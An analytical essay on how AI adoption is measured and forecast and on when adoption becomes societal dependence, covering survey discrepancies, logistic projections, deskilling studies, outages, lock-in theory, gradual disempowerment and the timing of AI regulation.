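Displacement of search engines is harder to judge. An OpenAI executive said in November 2026 that people make about a fifth as many search-type queries in ChatGPT as in Google, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿*, 2026). Message counts from mid-2025 suggested a ratio of about 4%. The increase is large, but we can't tell from it how many of those queries people would otherwise have typed into Google.

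### Why the figures disagree

At the end of 2025, three American surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. Brown (2026) argues in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that all three could be right, because the Census Bureau counted firms, another survey counted workers, and the Atlanta Fed weighted firms by number of employees.

Measures of AI adoption can differ widely depending on what they count. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth firm has 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and only a quarter of its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, firms that use AI employ 91% of workers, and about 23% of workers use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI in winter 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

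Adoption estimates depend as much on the choice of firms as on the weights. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with two higher ones. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 55.9% of its American customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents worldwide said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's customers aren't typical businesses either, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product. However, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) points out that Ramp's data leave out employees who use free tools.

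The wording of a survey question can matter even more. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that a firm that uses AI only for customer service is not using it in the same way as a firm that needs it to make its product. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double in a few weeks.

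The bureau changed the question again in October 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that a presidential order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Adoption was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so the new name seems to have made little difference so far.

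The Pew Research Center's figures have a similar break. Its *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows an increase from a third in 2024, but the 2024 question asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot. Someone who had tried one once and given up would have counted then but probably not in 2026, so use may have grown more than the figures show.

Adoption figures also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In February 2026, 24% of U.S. adults used chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). A Gallup poll reported by KSL found that 12% of employed Americans used AI daily in their job, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half used it at least a few times a year. A forecaster could defend any of the three Gallup figures as the share of workers who "use AI".

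Companies' user counts are probably too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person can be counted several times because of multiple accounts, devices or browser cookies. This affects the trend less if the amount of double counting stays the same, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

### Forecasts that have come due

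The table includes one forecast with a date still ahead, because its progress is easy to check.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses: 9% of them using AI by mid-2025 | Early 2025 | In line with the forecast |
| American businesses: 22% using AI within six months | Winter 2025–26 | 20.6–21.8% in mid-2026 |
| Gartner: over 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI by 2026 | 2023 | 41% to almost 90%, depending on the survey |
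| OpenAI: a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | By 2025 | About seven months late |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | True of many teams at Anthropic, by his account; about half of Google's code |
| Expert panel: AI assisting 18% of American work hours in 2030 | 2025 | 6.3% in spring 2026 |

The most accurate forecasts came from businesses predicting their own adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared what businesses had told the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 with what they were doing by the end of June. The forecast from the following winter was at most 1.5 percentage points too high, whereas assuming that adoption would stay at 18% would have been about three percentage points too low. Later expectations were slightly too low. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*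 (2026) reports that 20 to 23% of businesses surveyed up to early May expected to be using AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by early October. These forecasts were easy because businesses were predicting their own decisions only six months ahead.

Gartner, the consultancy that also expected a 25% fall in search volume, predicted a much faster change. Techlife's *Generative AI Boom* quotes its forecast that over 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. That requires a k of about 1.4 a year, faster than e-books grew in their best years. McKinsey's survey results would support the forecast. In the Census data, however, only 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, averaged over six surveys up to early October 2026. Gartner's wording was "will have used", so a company that tried a tool in 2024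 and then dropped it counts towards the 80%. The forecast may well be correct as worded and still be a poor guide to regular use.

OpenAI had a more specific target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*, reported at the end of July that ChatGPT had almost reached it, seven months behind plan. That miss is small compared with carmakers' misses on their electric car targets.

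Amodei's forecast has the same weakness as Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Amodei knew what AI could do, and his own engineers worked with the newest models, but he didn't limit his forecast to companies like his.

Some observers predicted too little growth. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large American companies, from about 14% to 12%. Adoption seemed to have reached its limit, but the survey was noisy and the decline had lasted only two months. Willison updated the chart a year later. The survey's wording had changed, so the old and new figures cannot be compared directly, but use in these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

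The expert panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. The median member expected assisted work hours to rise from 4.1% in November 2024 to 18% in 2030. A logistic curve through the 4.1% and the latest figure of 6.3%, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 18% in spring 2030. The forecast is on course so far, though less than a third of the time has passed. Participants in an earlier exercise by the institute badly underestimated AI. In 2022 it asked people with strong forecasting records how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their median answer was 2.3%, and that of AI specialists was 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Those were forecasts of capability, which can advance much faster than use.

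### Three ceilings for one series

The survey by Bick and colleagues is the best basis for a projection because its eight quarterly figures all come from the same questions. The table shows logistic curves fitted to those figures with three assumed ceilings. A ceiling of 100% means that every working-age adult eventually uses generative AI, while 70% means that most current non-users never will. The third column gives a hindcast for each curve, which predicts the last quarter's share using only the first four quarters. The actual share was 61.8%.

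| Ceiling | k per year | Hindcast for spring 2026 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.79 | 58.5% | 68% | 70% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 59.8% | 74% | 81% |
| 100% | 0.39 | 60.4% | 78% | 88% |

When the curves are fitted to all eight quarters, each one comes within 1.6 percentage points of every observation, and a survey of this kind could easily have errors that large. The data therefore don't determine the adoption ceiling, even though more than half of adults already use the technology. The hindcasts were all too low, and the one with the lowest ceiling was the furthest off, which is weak evidence for a higher ceiling.

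The curves also overestimate early use. Extended back to the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, they put the share of users at 20 to 28%, but hardly anyone used generative AI then. Early growth must therefore have been much faster than a logistic curve allows, and it has slowed since. A similar slowdown in the replacement of landlines made the curve with a 100% ceiling too high, so 88% in 2030 is probably optimistic.

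The ranges so far, 68–78% for spring 2028 and 70–88% for spring 2030, reflect only the choice of ceiling. Backtests suggest they should be wider. In Wagenvoort's tests, ranges meant to contain 68% of outcomes contained only 33%. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the true spread was about 2.3 times the stated one. Widening the ranges by that factor on the Fisher–Pry line's logarithmic scale, which keeps values from exceeding 100%, gives 60–83% for spring 2028 and 51–94% for spring 2030.

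This correction is rough. Wagenvoort tested forecasts of dates for technologies that had reached only a tenth of their ceilings, so the test may exaggerate the uncertainty here. The ranges have no exact probability because the three ceilings were chosen by judgement. The lower end for 2030 is below today's share, which would require people to stop using AI. That seems unlikely, but margarine and e-books both lost share after years of growth.

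The share of work hours that involve AI is much harder to project, because the data cover so little of the curve. Logistic curves through 4.1% and 6.3% reach about 9% in spring 2030 if the ceiling is 10%, 15% if it is 30%, and 18% if it is 100%. Wagenvoort's forecasts from similarly early data were typically off by a factor of about 2.5. Applying that error to the middle curve gives a range of 6 to 38%, and about half of outcomes would fall outside it. An employer can be fairly confident that most staff will use AI in 2030, but not about how much of their work will involve it.

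### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, products built with those methods, people's first use of the products, and the reorganisation of work around them. Better methods can arrive every few months, but organisations change only as fast as people learn new habits, managers redesign jobs and legislators adapt rules. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

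Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the evidence that generative AI has spread unusually fast. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that it had spread at work as quickly as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, and that its overall adoption was faster than that of computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while chatbots are free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

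Later data mostly fit their argument. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of users rose by 17 percentage points and the share of assisted work hours by about two. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

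*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe and within Europe, partly because workforces and firms differ. Adoption also depended on how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. Europeans can buy much the same assistants as Americans, so product differences can't explain the transatlantic gap. A projection from American data should not be used to forecast adoption worldwide.

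Even slow diffusion may not have to take as long as electricity did. Assisted work hours grew by about a third a year. If the assisted share of hours followed a logistic curve to 100% at that pace, it would take about 15 years to rise from about 10% in early 2028 to 90% in the early 2040s.

### The case for fast diffusion

The main counterargument is that assistants don't face some of the obstacles that delayed earlier technologies. Mobile phones needed masts and electric cars need chargers, but anyone with a phone can start using an assistant within a minute. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's time with eight and a half years for Facebook. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives Facebook six years, probably counting from 2006, when it opened to the general public. ChatGPT was faster by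 either count. But not needing new infrastructure mainly speeds up sign-ups, the part of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor consider least important.

Assistants also improve every few months, so a curve fitted to past use describes how people responded to products that have since been replaced. Griliches noted that better hybrid seed would raise the ceiling on its adoption. ChatGPT took about five months to grow from 900 million weekly users to a billion, a slowdown that a forecaster could have mistaken for the top of an S-curve. It then added about 200 million in 60 days, 金融界 reports. It is unclear whether a better product caused the jump, because promotions or changes in how users are counted could also have produced it.

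Much of the cost of adopting a technology is human labour, because someone has to connect it to the firm's files, write down how the work is done and adapt old systems. Earlier technologies such as the tractor couldn't do this work themselves, but AI agents can do some of it. Agents are assistants that carry out long tasks by operating software, so they can write the connecting software or use the old programs through the same screens as an employee. The cost of adoption would then fall as AI improves, an effect that models of technology diffusion leave out.

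Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that labour is only part of what adoption requires. An agent can't give itself permission to see patients' records or accept liability for a mistake. The history of radiology supports this view, since rules about such matters kept people reading scans. But much office work has no such rules, and the main obstacle there may well be the effort of setup. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the delay in each line of work comes from labour that an agent can do.

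The share of work hours in which people use AI is a partial test of whether adoption has accelerated. The logistic curves put this share at between 8.5% and 11% in spring 2028, for any assumed ceiling between 10% and 100%. A share above 15% would mean that adoption had clearly accelerated. But a share of 10% would not rule out acceleration, because the measure leaves out work that an agent does overnight while its owner sleeps. If agents spread, surveys will need to ask how much finished work came from them.

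### Computing power

Each use of an assistant also takes computing power, and an agent that works through hundreds of steps needs far more than a chatbot that answers one question. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit agents better. Epoch AI, a research group, expects this growth to slow.

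If an agent needs ten times as much computing power as a chat for the same hour of work, switching that work from chatbots to agents would require a tenfold increase in capacity. That would take about 18 months at 4.6-fold growth a year, or two and a half years at 2.5-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. By this calculation, a shortage of chips would delay the switch by a year or two rather than by decades. The delay would be longer if agents need a hundred times as much computing power, or if companies use most of the new chips to train models.

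A shortage would also affect some measures of adoption more than others. Companies would probably limit free users first, by giving them weaker models or fewer messages, and most of them would still count as weekly users. The number of paying customers is a better guide to demand for heavy use. OpenAI's paying customers grew by about 70%, from about 59 million in February 2026 to more than 100 million in December, while its weekly users grew by a third. Still, only about one in twelve of its users pays.

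## When adoption becomes dependence

Society depends on a technology when withdrawing it would be very disruptive because the fallback (the older method, skill or equipment that could take over) has decayed or gone. Adoption figures don't measure this because they only count users, and a company can use an assistant for every task and still be able to stop next week. Dependence affects safety leverage, which is the ability of governments, developers or the public to slow, change or withdraw a system without more disruption than they can bear.

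### Measuring the cost of going back

Suppose 100 people in a call centre each answer 100 queries a day. With an assistant, each can answer 150, so 67 people could do the work. In the first year the company keeps everyone and customers get quicker answers. If the assistant disappeared, the staff could still answer all 10,000 queries a day. In the second year the company lets 33 people go. Without the assistant, the other 67 would leave 3,300 queries a day unanswered, or about 400,000 over the six months it might take to hire and train replacements. All the staff used the assistant in both years, but the company became dependent on it only in the second.

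Dependence lags behind adoption because organisations usually keep the old method for a while, out of caution or because nobody has got round to removing it. American telephone companies did this with copper lines. The table lists four things to measure.

| Measure | Question to ask | Evidence on AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Could the old method handle today's volume of work? | About 2% of American businesses say AI recently reduced their employment |
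| Skill | Do people do as well without the tool as before they had it? | Mixed results, mostly from small studies |
| Cost | How much more work does the old method take? | About 2.2% of American work hours |
| Time | How long would it take to rehire, retrain and rebuild? | Very little |

American workers estimate that generative AI saves them, on average, a little under an hour in a 40-hour week. Losing that time would be a nuisance, so by this measure American workplaces were not yet dependent on assistants in spring 2026. The loss would be much larger for some programmers and small firms.

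### Skill after the software is gone

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software. They compared 795 procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a margin of error from a 1.6-point fall to a 10.5-point fall.

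*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled.

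In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they lost it. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
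| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work. Relying on the software may dull doctors' attention, but the effect may fade once they stop using it.

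The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it. Still, the speed of recovery matters more for dependence than the size of the initial drop, because hospitals could stop using the software without much harm if lost skill comes back within months.

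Experiments on learning point more consistently towards harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had an assistant for twelve problems and then worked on three more without it. They solved fewer of the last three than a control group and gave up more often. But more people had dropped out of the control group, and some in the AI group may have used the assistant to pass the entry test, both of which would exaggerate the gap.

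*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle study in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 11% fewer items a minute on their own than people who hadn't (3.42 versus 3.86). Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker participants asked more. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice programmers learned with or without AI. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, especially if they used the AI passively.

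The design of an AI assistant seems to affect whether people lose skill by using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that assistants that guide people instead of giving answers can prevent this loss, but that people who used them have not yet done better on their own than people who learned without AI.

These experiments are about acquiring a skill rather than keeping one, and failure to acquire skills may be the larger problem for dependence. A profession can lose a skill without any member forgetting it if trainees never learn it and older members retire. That would take decades in medicine, but perhaps only a few years in a trade with high staff turnover.

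### Outages, a withdrawn model and two school bans

Interruptions show how people manage without the technology. *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026) reported that the three assistants failed at the same time on 3 September 2026. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counted over 35,000 American complaints about ChatGPT, which OpenAI reported fixed the same day. For most users the nearest substitute for one assistant is another, so a joint failure is a better test of whether they can return to older methods than the failure of one assistant. The number of complaints indicates how many people noticed, but it is weak evidence of how much work stopped.

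Outages of AI assistants appear to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla, which counted days when a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Four assistants had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them Claude's. But Ookla calculated the usual number from all sixteen months of data, so a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more often towards the end, even if its outages had become no worse.

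Italy had a longer interruption in spring 2023, when its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass such blocks also rose, so some of the recovery probably came from programmers who had regained access. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and a similar block today might do more harm.

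Users can also depend on one particular model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model's manner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that by then only about 0.1% of users, possibly several hundred thousand people, still chose it each day. Both times users still had an assistant at least as capable, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of how people would react to losing assistants altogether.

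Some school districts have withdrawn the technology, at least in part. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of AI up to 8th grade for the school year, affecting nearly 600,000 students (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). High schools may use a few approved tools. On the same day Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for about 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

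The districts could do this easily because they still had the teachers, textbooks and lesson plans for ordinary teaching. If they had cut staff and relied on AI tutors, a ban announced in the first week of term would have been close to impossible. The bans also still allow students to use assistants at home, and New York's ban puts few limits on staff.

Both districts had banned ChatGPT once already, in the winter of 2022–23, and softened the bans within months. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if they try to loosen the current restrictions, because parents and teachers have formed groups to defend them.

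### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

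Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. He used "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and he also asked how long the correction would take. He thought that technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, are harder to correct from the start. An assistant looks easy for users to correct, since a subscription costs little and ends in a month, but much harder for suppliers, because data centres have all four features.

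Collingridge also described how forecasts can create dependence. Energy planners who fear shortages build for a high forecast of demand. Customers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast seems to have been right. He called this the hedging circle. His advice was to keep several options open, to prefer choices with low fixed costs, and to keep looking for errors after a technology is in wide use.

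Some evidence suggests the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that control usually lags behind a technology and then catches up. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Regulators did well where they already understood how the harm arose, as with known pollutants, and where a few competent organisations ran the risky equipment, as in aviation. They did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people behave, and with technologies too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group. It also warns that catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

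### Lock-in and its critics

Economists explain entrenchment by lock-in, in which early choices make later ones hard to change. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that three things fixed the layout in the 1890s. Typists had to know the layout of the machines they used. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful to typists. Typists could not easily unlearn the skill, so manufacturers found it cheaper to change their machines than to retrain typists.

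David used an urn to show how chance can decide such a contest. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Early draws thus have a lasting effect on the mix. W. Brian Arthur and his colleagues proved that if the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough with its share, one colour ends up filling practically the whole urn. Nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be, and it need not represent the better technology.

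Two economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, dispute that this happens much in real markets. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, went back to the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its rival, the Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, then separated three claims that others had run together:

- An early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any other.
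- The choice was sensible given what people knew, and only later turned out badly.
- People knew, or could have known, of a better option that was worth the cost of switching, and still did not take it.

They accept that the first two are common, but they consider only the third a market failure and think it is rare. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replied that the critics had misunderstood what his argument implied for policy.

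Most of this dispute is irrelevant to safety, because a regulator who wants to withdraw a dangerous system faces the cost of switching whether or not the original choice was a mistake. The second claim describes the worrying case quite well, since people could adopt assistants for good reasons and discover a serious fault ten years later. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that nobody had erred, but the regulator would still wish that someone had paid to keep the fallback.

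David's three causes apply unevenly to assistants. People instruct them in ordinary language, so switching from one company's product to another's takes much less retraining than learning a new keyboard layout. That makes lock-in to a single supplier fairly weak, at least until firms have built agents into their own systems. Lock-in to assistants in general could be stronger, because a firm that gave them up alone would have to compete with firms that had not. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, a railway rarely changes its track width unless its neighbours do too.

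### Whether dependence weakens control

The strongest claim about dependence is that it could permanently remove human control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they cannot run without people's work. Workers can strike, consumers have wages to spend, and a state funded by income tax needs its citizens to prosper. If AI does the work, those pressures weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Firms and countries that limited their use of AI would lose out to competitors that did not.

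Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills once they believe AI will take them over, without waiting for it to do so. Dependence could then come earlier than adoption figures suggest, and a substitution forecast can do harm simply because people believe it. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would have become dependent on AI that still could not do the whole job.

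*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence declines. Both trends might not continue together, since a society with failing institutions might struggle to build chips and power stations. The early data also look very different from the scenario. American labour's share of national income has been about 60% for a century, and people use AI in about 6% of work hours. These figures don't refute the scenario, because Kulveit and colleagues are writing about AI that can do nearly all human work.

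The opposing view is that wide use makes control easier, because it brings more incidents that the public hears about, more voters who care, and companies with more revenue to lose. The best evidence is the American car safety law of 1966. By then nearly four in five households owned a car, the country could not have done without cars, and well over a million Americans had died on the roads. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of the cars, and General Motors made matters worse for itself by having detectives investigate him. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it in either house. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968, sixteen months after the president signed the law. Deaths per mile driven fell by about a tenth in the decade before 1966 and by about 40% in the decade after, although lower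 speed limits from 1974 account for some of the later drop.

The school bans fit this view too. New York dropped its first ban within months, when few parents had seen what chatbots did to homework. The second came after parents and teachers had protested against a looser draft policy, and it has supporters. This evidence suggests that control became politically easier as use spread, the reverse of what Collingridge expected.

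But Congress required changes to cars and never considered banning them. Dependence makes a technology hard to withdraw, but it has much less effect on how hard it is to modify, for example by adding seat belts. The public pressure that comes with wide use therefore helps most when a modification would fix the problem. If the only remedy for a dangerous AI system were to switch it off, dependence would make acting much harder. The car law also came some sixty years after cars went into mass production. Car crashes are frequent and visible, and each does limited damage, so the country could learn from them. Regulators would have much less to learn from if a failure were rare and did most of its damage at once.

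### A rule that takes four years

Suppose a government wants a rule in force before society depends on assistants, and the rule takes four years to write and enforce. The best forecast puts dependence eight years away but could be off by a factor of two either way, so dependence could come in as little as four years or as many as sixteen. To be safe, the government would have to start at least four years before dependence.

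The four years are optimistic, judging by the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024.

| Part of the AI Act | Date | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Power to fine those makers | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, as first planned | August 2026 | 5.3 |
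| The same rules after postponement | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products, after postponement | August 2028 | 7.3 |

Only the bans met a four-year schedule. The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and the European Parliament and member governments agreed to them in 2026. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the original proposal, so legislators also had to add rules for a kind of product that the first draft barely covered. The process took longer if counted from 2020, when the Commission published its plans in a white paper.

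The next table compares the four-year rule with one that takes 6.6 years.

| Dependence arrives in | Latest start, four-year rule | Latest start, 6.6-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Now | 2.6 years ago |
| 8 years | In 4 years | In 1.4 years |
| 16 years | In 12 years | In 9.4 years |

The government doesn't know which row applies. To estimate the risk of waiting, we can assume a two-in-three chance that the true time is within a factor of two of eight years, with errors spread evenly around eight years on a logarithmic scale. The chance that dependence arrives before the rule is then as follows.

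| Work starts | Four-year rule | 6.6-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 16% | 39% |
| In 2 years | 34% | 54% |
| In 4 years | 50% | 66% |

For the four-year rule, waiting two years for better data raises the chance of being late by 18 percentage points. Suppose a government that starts now will certainly have to rewrite the rule from scratch, without losing time, while one that waits gets it right the first time. Starting now is still better if being late is more than about five and a half times as bad as having to rewrite the rule. For any serious risk, being late is probably that much worse, since drafting costs little and only enforcement imposes large costs on companies.

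Better data would also help least if dependence is close, which is the case that matters most. If dependence is four years away, a government that waits two years may learn the date, but will then have only two years for a job that takes four. Data would help more if dependence is far off, when the government could safely wait anyway. The forecast may also be less certain than its range suggests. If the range is as overconfident as Wagenvoort's ranges for dates were, a rule that takes four years to put in place has about a one-in-three chance of being late, even if work on it starts today.

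This calculation counts a late rule as a failure. That is too harsh for rules like seat belt requirements, which still help when they come late. It does fit a rule that lets a regulator withdraw a system, because that power is of little use once nobody can manage without the system.

A government can also delay dependence. It could require hospitals to have doctors do some procedures without AI, or firms in critical services to show that they can run for a month without their AI assistants. If such measures moved the central estimate for dependence from eight years to twelve, the chance that the 6.6-year rule would be late would fall from 39% to 19%. Most governments could expect a smaller gain from writing the rule faster.
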